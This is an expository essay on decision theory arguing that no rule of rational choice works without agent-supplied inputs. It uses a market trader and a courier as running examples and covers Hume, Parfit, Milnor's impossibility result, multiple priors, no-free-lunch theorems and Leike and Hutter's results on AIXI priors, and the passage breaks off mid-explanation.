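# Why there is no absolute standard of rational choice, and how failure is excused as accidental or unavoidable

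## What an absolute standard of rational choice would be

Decision theory studies choices between actions whose results the chooser cannot fully control or foresee. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it start from one rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The rule is precise enough to program, but applying it requires goals and probabilities, and people who agree on every observable fact can supply different ones. An absolute standard would be a rule that distinguishes rational actions from irrational ones without these inputs, and whether one could exist is an old question. Many theorists do without such a rule and call an agent rational if it never fails its own goals in a way it could have avoided. They count any other failures as accidents or as beyond the agent's powers.

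### A decision problem and its parts

A *decision problem* consists of a set of available actions, a set of possible states of the world, and the outcome of each action in each state. Take a market trader who has room on her stall for one product and must load the van at dawn. She can take soup or ice cream, the day can turn out cold or warm, and her takings will be these:

| | Cold day | Warm day |
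|---|---|---|
| Soup | £90 | £30 |
| Ice cream | £10 | £150 |

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. If the trader wants only money, and wants each pound as much as the last, pounds will do as utilities. The *expected utility* of an action is then the sum, over all the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome in it:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

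Let p be the probability she gives to a warm day. Soup has an expected utility of 90(1 − p) + 30p, or 90 − 60p, and ice cream has 10(1 − p) + 150p, or 10 + 140p. The two are equal at p = 0.4. She should load soup if p is below 0.4 and ice cream if it is above. At p = 0.5, for example, ice cream has an expected utility of 80 and soup has 60.

A *policy* specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. "Ice cream if yesterday was warm, otherwise soup" is a simple policy for a whole season, and one can calculate its expected utility just as for a single choice.

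Suppose the trader owes £25 in rent this evening, will lose the stall if she cannot pay, and cares about nothing else today. Takings of £25 or more count as 1 and anything less as 0. Soup brings in enough for the rent in either weather, but ice cream does so only on a warm day. Soup therefore *dominates* ice cream, which means it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. So with p at 0.5, and the same weather and prices, she should load ice cream if she wants money and soup if she wants to keep the stall.

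### The four inputs

An *absolute standard* of rational choice would be a rule that determines which actions are rational in every decision problem from the facts alone, without anyone having to choose an input. Many rules fall short of this because they work only when one action dominates the others. The rule may allow ties, but two people who know all the facts and apply it correctly must always reach the same verdict.

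To meet that definition a rule would have to do without four things that ordinary decision theory takes as given:

- **Ends**, meaning what the agent wants for its own sake: the trader's money or her stall.
- **Probabilities.** The value of p decided between soup and ice cream, and careful people with the same weather records can disagree about it.
- **A way of evaluating what follows from an action.** Expected utility averages over the states, whereas a cautious trader might give extra weight to the worst of them. Theorists also disagree about whether to count only what an action causes or everything it is evidence for.
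- **Limits that count as the agent's own**: what the trader can do, find out and work out before the van has to leave.

The trader's desires are facts about her, but a rule to "do whatever best serves the ends you in fact have" still requires someone to choose which of those desires count. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, set out three versions of the idea. On the Instrumental Theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. The Deliberative Theory replaces these with the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. The Critical Theory also excludes desires that are irrational in themselves. A fourth candidate, the Self-interest Theory, is based on what would be best for the person herself rather than on her present desires.

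The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also raises the question of whether a person's reasons depend on her beliefs or on her actual circumstances. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle she thinks contains gin actually contains petrol. She has reason to mix the drink on the first view but not on the second. Her desires are the same on both views, so "serve the ends you have" covers more than one standard, and choosing among them requires an input besides her desires.

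### Ends: Hume and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Most people who hold that reason cannot judge ends trace the view to the Scottish philosopher Hume's *Treatise* (1739–40). Hume allowed only two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. It can rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person acting on it can mistake causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve the end. In his view no other passion is unreasonable, so even someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to "the scratching of my finger" makes no error of reasoning.

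Hume argued for this by saying that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that a passion cannot be true or false because it does not represent anything. Taken strictly, the argument proves more than most Humeans want. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hume put the fault in the mistaken belief even when somebody picks the wrong means, and many readers conclude that he recognised no rational requirements on action at all. Two cases tell against the strict view. The philosopher John Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he must go out through the open window, but sits singing on the sill until the flames reach him. The man is plainly irrational, though he has no false beliefs. The second case is a driver who stays on the wrong motorway to Memphis because he has good evidence that it is the right one, and who is not irrational despite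 his false belief.

The moderate position now called Humean is that reason judges means but not ends. If it is right, there can be no absolute standard, because no action can be called rational until the agent's ends are specified. If the stricter reading of Hume is right, no action is ever irrational, so no standard could separate rational actions from irrational ones.

Coherence might be a requirement that binds everybody, whatever their ends, but it does not determine how they should resolve a conflict between their attitudes. The man on the windowsill has attitudes that do not fit together, and we can see that without judging his wish to live. He can restore the fit by climbing out or by ceasing to intend to live, and coherence favours neither. Means-end reasoning has a similar gap because it only passes reasons from ends to means. If it were the whole of practical reason, there would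 be no reasons for the ends, and so none to pass to the means.

Parfit thought the Humeans were wrong about which desires can be rationally criticized. He held that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire is open to rational criticism when it gives its owner no reason to act. His best-known case is an imaginary hedonist who cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to what happens on future Tuesdays. He will choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday pain will be worse, that he will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as anyone would. Parfit concludes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

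He supported it with two cases closer to ordinary life. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. He will choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to the victims of any disaster within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Both men draw an arbitrary line based only on when or where the suffering happens, which has no bearing on the suffering itself.

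The philosopher Sharon Street took the other side in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her argument, the man seems less mad when one imagines him in detail. If he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes, he feels pain that day with detachment, as a monk feels hot coals, and it is no longer obvious that he suffers. The paper replies with a further test, in which the man must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday when his brain has been altered so that he believes it is Wednesday and cannot detach himself. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but only suffered less on them. If he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

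That seems a fair objection to the monk-like version of the case. It is a weaker objection to Street's general position, which Walden contrasts with a Kantian one, that an agent's reasons depend on evaluative starting points the agent merely happens to have. Someone who holds that position can accept the test, let the man choose the brainwashed Tuesday, and deny that he has made a mistake. The only remaining objection to his choice is a strong intuition that most people share, but a Humean will say that this intuition reflects how strange the man is. One can also decline to judge whether his preference is rational. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* defends the view that some preferences about the timing of pleasures and pains are neither rational nor irrational.

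Even if Parfit is entirely right, we are not much closer to an absolute standard, because nearly every desire passes his test. The trader's wish for money and her wish to keep the stall both pass, and so do a love of cold showers and a whim (borrowed from Thomas Nagel) that there should be parsley on the moon. Parfit was even ready to defend couples who leap from a precipice at the height of their ecstasy because they want their lives to end at the best point. Under the Critical Theory, each person should fulfil the desires that remain once the irrational ones are removed, and these differ from person to person.

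A standard of rational choice that didn't take people's ends as an input would need a theory in which value that is independent of what people want determines everyone's ultimate ends and ranks them when they compete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of this general type value-based, and illustrates them with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war. A desire-based theory implies that he ought to press the button, which a value-based theory presumably would not. A complete ranking would also have to settle harder cases than the madman's, such as how many pounds the trader's stall is worth.

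### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"There is no absolute standard of rational choice" can mean that no such standard exists, that not everyone agrees on one, or that nobody can defend one without assuming it. The last two claims are much easier to support, but neither implies the first.

*Realism* is the view that there are facts about what we should do or think, and *anti-realism* is the denial of that view. A realist's first reply is that disagreement shows only that some of the parties are wrong. A reader's comment on *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an anti-realist essay, offers a parallel. Before modern chemistry, metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had their own way of sorting materials, and they might well have concluded, wrongly, that no account was best. The parallel shows that people can disagree even when one account is best, but it is no evidence that decision theory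 will go the same way as chemistry. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, notes that conclusions about what is rational ideally lead to action, while scientific conclusions need not.

An absolute standard could exist even if people disagreed about it and could defend it only by circular argument. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too but still refuses the conclusion, and so on without end. Nobody can argue the tortoise into accepting the rule of inference, because every argument uses that rule, yet hardly anyone concludes that the rule is unsound. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has tried to use the same regress against realism about rationality. She asks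 why, if it is a fact that you ought to be coherent, you ought to apply that fact. Citing another fact only raises the same question. Realists answer that anyone who asks why they should act on facts about what they should do has not understood those facts.

A more serious challenge is how anyone could know such facts. Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection shaped our evaluative intuitions without selecting for their accuracy, so they would match independent facts about what we should do only by an odd coincidence. Even if this argument succeeds, the facts could still exist without anyone being able to detect them, though few people would want a standard of that kind.

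*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues directly that no absolute standard exists. Asking which decision theory is better means asking which would lead to better outcomes, and that question has no content until we choose a comparison. We could compare people who in fact choose as the theory recommends, people who sincerely adopt it, or programmers who build it into their machines. The essay lists eight comparisons and argues that different ones favour different theories. Once the comparison is precise enough, the winner follows by definition, leaving nothing to debate. The essay presents this as a strong prima facie case rather than a proof, which seems right, since a realist can hold that only one of the eight comparisons matters.

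Many members of the online "rationalist" community call themselves anti-realists and also argue at length about which decision theory is correct. In *Realism and Rationality*, written for that community, Garfinkel (2019) pointed out that if anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct, so these members resemble an atheist who eagerly follows disputes over which god is the true one.

Garfinkel argues against defining "should" in natural terms, for instance as "would maximise the expected fulfilment of desire", and illustrates an objection he takes from Parfit with an example. A dying man can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. Weighted by its probability, the pleasure amounts to exactly one year and cancels the torture, so the lollipop makes the expected value slightly positive. One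 theorist advises him to accept, and another advises him to refuse because he is almost certain to suffer for nothing. They seem to disagree about something, but on the proposed definition the first theorist's advice is a tautology and the second's is a contradiction.

One reader of the post compared talk of what people should do to a physicist's remark that two events happened at the same time, which is a convenient and harmless shorthand as long as everybody could supply the frame of reference if asked. Another held that "if you want X, do Y" is usually an ordinary claim about cause and effect, like directions to a bakery. Garfinkel replied with a conversation in which Alice says that meat is the most effective source of protein, so if you want protein you should eat meat. Bob objects that nobody should eat meat, however much they want protein. If Bob's objection makes sense, Alice's second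 claim did more than repeat her first. The same reader gave a simple explanation, which is that Alice was assuming her listener's other goals were the usual ones, and Bob rejected that assumption. On this account, they disagree about an unstated goal.

Garfinkel's argument shows what anti-realists must give up, but it does not refute anti-realism, and he does not quite call himself a realist. He grants that comparing how well algorithms perform involves no "should" once the measure of performance is precise enough. Anti-realists can therefore keep every theorem and comparison in decision theory, as long as they specify the measure each one uses, but they must give up the claim that one theory is simply correct.

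### The courier: a good decision with a bad result

Any standard of rational choice has to grade decisions separately from their results. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) says that facts give us reasons, while the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs. If I falsely believe that my hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, though I have no reason to jump.

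Results are an even worse guide to whether a choice was rational when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a courier must deliver a parcel by noon. The bridge gets him there in time with probability 0.9 and the ring road with probability 0.7. He cares only about being on time, so arriving in time counts as 1, arriving late counts as 0, and the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.7. He takes the bridge and is late. His lateness alone doesn't show that he did anything wrong, because over a hundred such mornings the bridge would make him late about ten times and the ring road about thirty. Whether he did depends on how he came to be late, which could have happened in at least four ways.

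(a) The bridge closes by chance. This is *luck*, a good choice with a bad result. The ring road may have been clear all morning, but he had no sign that he should take it today.

(b) He turns into the wrong street. This is a *slip*, an action that departs from the agent's own plan. His decision was just as good as in (a). *Accidental failure* is failure caused by luck or a slip.

(c) He could have worked out the closure from the tide tables and the bridge's lifting schedule, both of which he had with him, but the calculation would have taken longer than the trip. This is *unavoidable failure*, meaning that he fell short of his ends and no choice or procedure open to him could be relied on to prevent it. Finishing the calculation would have made him late. He could have taken the ring road without doing the calculation, but he would have been accepting the worse odds on a hunch.

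(d) He had the closure notice in his hand but had not read it, and the ring road was clear. This is *avoidable failure*, because he could have made another choice that was recognisable as better at the time and would have prevented the failure.

Luck and unavoidable failure overlap as defined, since nothing the courier could have done in (a) would have guaranteed that he got there either. It helps to keep "luck" for cases where the result depended on chance, and "unavoidable" for cases where the facts already settled the result but the agent could not learn them in time.

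Version (d) seems the clearest of the four, but its label depends on how we write down the decision problem. If his only actions are "bridge" and "ring road", the bridge is the better choice by 0.9 to 0.7. He chose well on what he knew, and his lateness looks like bad luck. But the result changes if we add a third action, "read the notice, then choose", and assume for this version that only closures ever delay him on the bridge and that a notice always warns of them. Nine times in ten he will read that the bridge is open and be on time, and one time in ten he will read that it is closed and take the ring road. His chance of arriving by noon is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, less any reduction from the few seconds spent reading. Compared with that option, driving off without reading the notice was a mistake, which he could have recognised before he started the engine.

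Most people would count reading the notice among the courier's options. They would be less sure if it lay somewhere in a stack of forty delivery forms, and would leave it out if he could not read the language. There must be some limit on what counts as an option. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes a "Floating Decision Theory" under which a man falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building should float gently to the ground. Floating would certainly be best, but nobody thinks he fails by not doing it. One commenter replied that this is no defect in decision theory, which only has to rank the options an agent actually has. That is a good defence, but it means the list of options has to come from somewhere else. The courier's wish to be on time and his probabilities don't settle whether reading the notice belongs on it.

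## Choosing without agreed probabilities

The trader's choice between soup and ice cream depended on p, her probability of a warm day. Suppose she has just moved to a country whose climate she knows nothing about. She has no figure for p, but she must still choose what to sell before the van leaves at dawn. Mathematicians and economists have proposed several rules for making such choices using only the table of payoffs. If one of these rules were clearly right, nobody would have to choose probabilities.

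### Four rules, four different answers

*Laplace's rule* gives every state the same probability and then maximises expected utility. It rests on the principle, proposed by the French mathematician Laplace in 1774, that someone with no evidence favouring one case over another should treat them as equally probable.

*Wald's rule*, from the statistician Abraham Wald, considers only the worst outcome of each action and selects the action whose worst outcome is best. *Hurwicz's rule* takes the best outcome into account too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz set it out in short notes of 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. It gives each action the score

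α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's optimism. An agent with α = 0 follows Wald's rule.

*Savage's rule* selects the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest. An action's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, though Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans, who had the idea in 1948.

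These rules disagree when applied to the trader's table. Wald's rule favours soup, because her worst day brings in £30 with soup and £10 with ice cream. Laplace's rule favours ice cream, which averages £80 when the probabilities are equal, while soup averages £60. Savage's rule also favours ice cream, because the most she can regret is £80 with ice cream and £120 with soup.

The mathematician John Milnor found a small example in which all four rules disagree. There are four actions and four states, and the payoffs are utilities:

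| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Hurwicz score, α = ½ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **1.25** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | **1** |

Laplace's rule selects A, Wald's selects B, Hurwicz's selects C and Savage's selects D. The best payoffs in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Savage's rule selects D because it falls short of each of these by exactly 1, while every other action falls short by at least 2 in some state. Under Hurwicz's rule, C scores 4α and B always scores 1, so an agent with α below a quarter should choose B.

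Three of these rules may seem simply bad, and Wald's looks the most vulnerable. Offered either £1 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing in one state and £1 million in another, someone following Wald's rule takes the £1, and would take even a certain penny over the gamble. That much caution makes sense against an opponent who will try to bring about the worst case, but that reason doesn't apply when the outcome depends on something like the weather.

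### Conditions that cannot all hold

A more systematic approach is to write down what any good rule should do and see which rules survive. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, did this in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, which he published as a book chapter in 1954. His conditions, in plain words, included these:

- *Ranking.* The rule ranks all the actions, with ties allowed. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
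- *Symmetry.* Relabelling the actions or the states makes no difference.
- *Domination.* An action that is better in every state ranks higher.
- *Added actions.* A new action on the list does not change how the old ones rank against each other.
- *Bonuses.* Adding the same amount to every action's payoff in one state does not change the ranking.
- *Split states.* Dividing a state into two states with identical payoffs does not change the ranking.
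- *Coin tosses.* If two actions are equally good, letting a fair coin choose between them is no worse.

Each looks reasonable by itself. The case for the bonus condition, for example, is that a payment the trader will get on cold days whatever she sells gives her no reason to sell one thing rather than another. But every one of the four rules breaks at least one condition:

| Rule | What it breaks | Example |
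|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Split states | Divide the trader's cold day into "cold and wet" and "cold and dry". Soup now averages £70 and ice cream about £57, so the choice switches from ice cream to soup. |
| Wald | Bonuses | The council pays every stallholder £100 on cold days. The worst case is now £30 with soup and £110 with ice cream, so the choice switches from soup to ice cream. |
| Hurwicz | Bonuses, coin tosses | Add 4 to every payoff in state 1 of Milnor's example, and C drops from first place to last. |
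| Savage | Added actions | Add a fifth action to Milnor's example with payoffs (5, 0, 0, 0). The largest regret is now 3 for A, 5 for C and 4 for the other three, so the choice switches from D to A. |

Hurwicz's criterion can score a coin toss between two equally ranked options lower than either option. When α = ½, the payoffs (0, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both score 2, but tossing a coin between them gives expected payoffs of (2, 2, 0, 0), which score only 1.

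Milnor's result is that no rule at all can satisfy every condition, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to see why. Start with two states, and compare a bet that pays 1 in the first with a bet that pays 1 in the second. By symmetry they are equally good. Now split the second state in two. The bets must still tie, so a bet that pays in one state out of three is exactly as good as a bet that pays in the other two. By symmetry again, this holds whichever state we single out. With that in hand, consider these four actions:

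(2, 2, 2)  (3, 1, 1)  (2, 2, 0)  (1, 1, 1)

Each action ties with the next. Going from (2, 2, 2) to (3, 1, 1), the agent gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the other two. Subtracting the bonuses common to both actions leaves the comparison between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which is a tie. The next two steps are the same, except that she gains in the second state and then in the third. So all four actions tie. But (2, 2, 2) is better than (1, 1, 1) in every state, so a tie between them contradicts domination.

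A follower of Wald can reply that the bonus condition is the one to drop, since Wald's rule satisfies all the others. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that a contradiction arises even without the bonus condition if Milnor's domination condition is slightly strengthened. Milnor's condition applies only to actions that are better in every state, and most people would extend it to ordinary dominance, which allows ties in some states. By symmetry, (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie. If the second state is split in two, (2, 1, 1) ties with (1, 2, 2). If the action (2, 2, 1) is then added, it also ties with (1, 2, 2), because the two differ only by exchanging the first and third states. Therefore (2, 1, 1) ties with (2, 2, 1), which is impossible under ordinary dominance because (2, 2, 1) dominates (2, 1, 1).

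Wald's and Hurwicz's rules avoid this contradiction only because both break ordinary dominance. They rank (0, 4, 0, 0) level with (0, 4, 4, 4), since the best and worst outcomes are the same. With infinitely many states, Wald's rule can even permit a choice that is worse than another in every state. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) describes a problem in which the agent and nature each pick a whole number. The payoff increases with the agent's number and decreases with nature's, but never falls below a certain floor. Picking a higher number is better in every state, yet the worst case is the same floor for every choice, so Wald's rule permits all of them. Mosquera and colleagues do not see this as a defect. They distinguish rational choice, which seeks the best action, from cautious choice, which tries to avoid disaster. Their position is consistent,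 but it requires choosing an aim, and the search was for a rule that does not require this.

The economist Ken Binmore thinks Laplace's rule is fatally flawed because splitting one state into two can change what it recommends. Gustafsson's proof suggests that this objection applies to every plausible rule, so it is no reason to prefer one of the others. The real difficulty is finding a way to divide up the states that isn't arbitrary. Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible action would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably produce a huge number of states, since for almost any split one can think of an action whose outcomes differ between the halves. Until someone finds a better principle, anyone who wants to choose without probabilities has to supply a list of states instead.

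### Savage's prior

Savage gave a different answer in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started with an agent's preferences among all possible acts and asked what follows if those preferences are coherent, rather than which rule an ignorant agent should follow. An act here is any assignment of outcomes to states.

Savage's axioms define coherence. One requires a complete and transitive ranking of the acts. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that when two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the agent's ranking of them depends only on the states where they differ. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies these and some more technical axioms will choose as if she had a single probability distribution over the states and a utility function, and always preferred the act with the higher expected utility. Her *prior* is the distribution she starts with, before any evidence.

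One can find the trader's prior by offering her a choice between bets. She can have £50 if tomorrow is warm, or £50 if she draws a red ball from an urn whose proportion of red balls she knows. Suppose she prefers the urn whenever more than 35% of the balls are red, and the weather bet whenever fewer are. Then her p is 0.35, even if she has never thought about probability.

An agent of this kind escapes Milnor's contradiction because she rejects the symmetry condition. She gives each state its own weight instead of treating states as interchangeable. If "cold" has a probability of 0.65 and she divides it into wet and dry, the probabilities of the two parts add up to 0.65 and her choice does not change.

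The axioms do not determine which prior a person should hold. A trader with p = 0.3 expects £72 from soup and £52 from ice cream, so she loads soup. Her neighbour, with p = 0.7, expects £48 from soup and £108 from ice cream, and loads ice cream. Both satisfy every axiom, and Savage's theorem does not settle which of them is right, just as Hume's account of reason did not rule out preferring the destruction of the world. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014) describes this as the outcome of a long retreat. Philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were willing to say what a rational person should want. In the early twentieth century, economists reduced rationality to consistency, a matter of form rather than content. By the end of the century, they were unsure which kind of consistency to require.

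Supporters of Savage see his axioms as compulsory. The statistician Dennis Lindley demanded that anyone who rejects the Bayesian approach say which axiom is unacceptable, a challenge that *On rereading Savage* (2021) repeats. Savage himself thought his theory was valid only in small worlds, which he distinguished from large ones with two proverbs. As *Making decisions in large worlds* explains, a world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. The trader's two products and two kinds of weather make a small world, but her whole career probably does not.

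### Convincing others and being convinced

Gilboa denies that rationality requires a prior, and he would decide which axioms bind people by how they themselves react to an analysis of their choices. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) had earlier set out a formal alternative for people whose evidence does not single out one probability. It gives the agent a set of priors and distinguishes two senses in which her choice can be rational. A choice is *objectively rational* if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince her that she is wrong.

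In their model, preferring one action to another is objectively rational if it has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. It is subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility, over all the priors in the set, is at least as high as the other's. Suppose the trader finds weather records from the neighbouring valleys, and they support any p from 0.3 to 0.5:

| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | Lowest |
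|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | £72 | £60 | £60 |
| Ice cream | £52 | £80 | £52 |

Neither choice is objectively rational, because each is worse than the other for some value of p that the records allow. She still has to load something, and soup is the better choice under the rule for subjective rationality, by £60 to £52. If the records had allowed only values of p from 0.5 to 0.7, ice cream would have been better at every value, and she could have proved it to anyone who accepted the records and her aim of making money.

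Each sense of rationality has its own list of axioms. Objective rationality keeps the axiom of *independence*, under which mixing two actions with the same third action, in the same proportions, does not change their ranking. It drops completeness, which requires every pair of actions to be ranked, because some pairs remain unranked. Subjective rationality keeps completeness, because decisions have to be made, but weakens independence. Gilboa and colleagues explain why with two bets on an event about which the agent knows nothing. One pays 1 if the event happens and the other pays 1 if it doesn't, so she ranks them equally. A half-and-half mixture of the two pays ½ for certain. She may well prefer that mixture to either bet, although under independence it can be no better, and she need not be embarrassed when somebody points this out. This answers Lindley, since one can give reasons for rejecting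 completeness or independence.

Two further axioms connect objective and subjective rationality. *Consistency* requires that an objectively rational preference also be subjectively rational. *Caution* requires the agent to choose an action with no uncertainty about probabilities over one that has it, unless she can prove that the uncertain action is at least as good. Consistency is hard to object to, but caution is much stronger. It makes the agent judge each action by its least favourable prior, which Gilboa and colleagues admit many people find extreme. An agent who drops caution can use a smaller set of priors for decisions than for proofs. She can even pick a single prior from the set, which makes her one of Savage's agents again.

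Objective rationality in this sense is as close as decision theory gets to an absolute standard, and its strength depends entirely on the set of priors. If the set contains every possible prior, including those that put all the probability on one state, anyone can prove that one action is better than another only by dominance, which means it does at least as well in every state. The subjective rule then becomes Wald's rule. To prove more than dominance, somebody has to exclude some priors, and Gilboa and colleagues accept that "what counts as hard evidence is ultimately a subjective matter". They would even call objective rationality "intersubjective" if the word were less cumbersome.

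### No free lunch

Perhaps experience can do what the axioms cannot. The trader will see the weather day after day, and one might hope for a method of learning that works well whatever the world is like. David Wolpert and William Macready published a famous obstacle to this hope in 1997, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Their theorem concerns procedures that search an unknown function for good values. There are finitely many points to look at and finitely many values a point can have, and a procedure never looks at the same point twice. It may use what it has seen so far to decide where to look next. For any two such procedures a₁ and a₂, and any sequence d of values seen in the first m looks,

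Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. If we count all functions equally, then, both procedures see every sequence of values equally often. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen will give them the same average.

Each of three drawers is either empty (0) or has a coin in it (1), which makes eight possible worlds. A searcher may open two drawers. Ann always opens the left drawer and then the middle one. Ben also opens the left drawer first, then opens the middle one if he found a coin and the right one if he did not.

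| World (left, middle, right) | Ann sees | Ben sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible sequences appears twice in Ann's column and twice in Ben's. Both find at least one coin in six of the eight worlds. Ben's cleverer method gains him a coin in the second world but loses him one in the third. No other way of choosing drawers would do better, because whatever a searcher has seen, each unopened drawer has a coin in exactly half of the worlds still possible.

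Averaging over all worlds equally is itself a prior, and a peculiar one. This is the usual reply to people who take the theorem to show that no method of search or learning is better than any other. Under this prior, a searcher who has found coins in 99 drawers should still give the hundredth a probability of one half. The prior also strongly favours totals near half. With a hundred drawers, it gives a probability of more than 96% that between 40 and 60 of them have coins. Someone else could start with equal probabilities for each possible number of coins. With three drawers, that gives a quarter each to zero, one, two and three coins, and after coins are found in the left and middle drawers, the probability of one in the right drawer is ¾. Both priors give every case equal probability, but the cases are worlds in the first and totals in the second, which is the problem of split states again.

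The reply is correct but incomplete. If the middle drawer always matches the left one, only four of the eight worlds are possible. Ben finds a coin in three of them and Ann in two, so Ben's method is better given that regularity. But if the right drawer always matches the left instead, the figures are reversed. The theorem allows that one method may be better in the actual world, but it shows that anyone who calls one method better is relying on some assumption about which worlds are more probable. The reply does not explain where that assumption should come from.

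### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One standard, *Pareto optimality*, appears to need no assumption about which environments are probable. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is the dominance test applied to whole environments instead of states. It cannot pick out a single best policy, but one might expect it to rule out the foolish ones.

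Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Pareto optimality rules out no policy in the setting they studied, not even one that does nothing forever. In that setting, an agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It wants to maximise its total reward, with later rewards discounted. The environment can be anything that a computer program could simulate.

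The proof constructs what Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments", which reward one policy and punish its rivals. Let P be any policy, and suppose a rival policy Q does at least as well as P in every environment and better in at least one.

1. Since Q does better than P in some environment, the two policies must behave differently at some point. Take the shortest history of actions, observations and rewards after which they choose different actions, and call the step where they part k.
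2. Build an environment that first plays back the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does.
3. At step k this environment checks the agent's action. If it is the one P would choose, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it is anything else, the agent gets 0 at every step from then on.
4. Before step k, P and Q earn exactly the same. From step k onwards P earns everything and Q earns nothing. So P does better in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that Q does at least as well everywhere.

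Suppose the steps have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, and the policies first differ at step 3. P then outscores Q in the buddy environment by ⅛ + 1/16 + …, or ¼. The environment is always computable, even when P is not, because a program for it needs to contain only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so the test still fails when restricted to environments of that kind.

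Doing nothing forever is still a poor policy in most environments that anyone cares about, but the proof shows that dominance cannot explain why. The explanation has to be that environments that highly reward an agent for doing nothing are improbable or unimportant, and that judgment requires a prior.

### A prior that enforces any policy

The most ambitious attempt at a prior for everything weights environments by their simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and a *universal prior* gives an environment of complexity K a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe thus gets about a thousand times as much weight as one that takes 20. Every computable environment gets some weight, and regular environments get more than irregular ones. Hutter had earlier used such a prior to define AIXI, an ideal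 Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments and maximises expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful as a definition of perfect behaviour for an agent that knows nothing at the start.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's behaviour can depend entirely on this choice. For any computable policy P, they construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow P.

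The dogmatic prior combines an ordinary universal prior with one additional environment, called the trap. As long as the agent follows P, the trap produces exactly the observations and rewards that the ordinary prior predicts. The first time the agent departs from P, its reward drops to 0 and stays there. The dogmatic prior gives the trap a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It is still a legitimate universal prior, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

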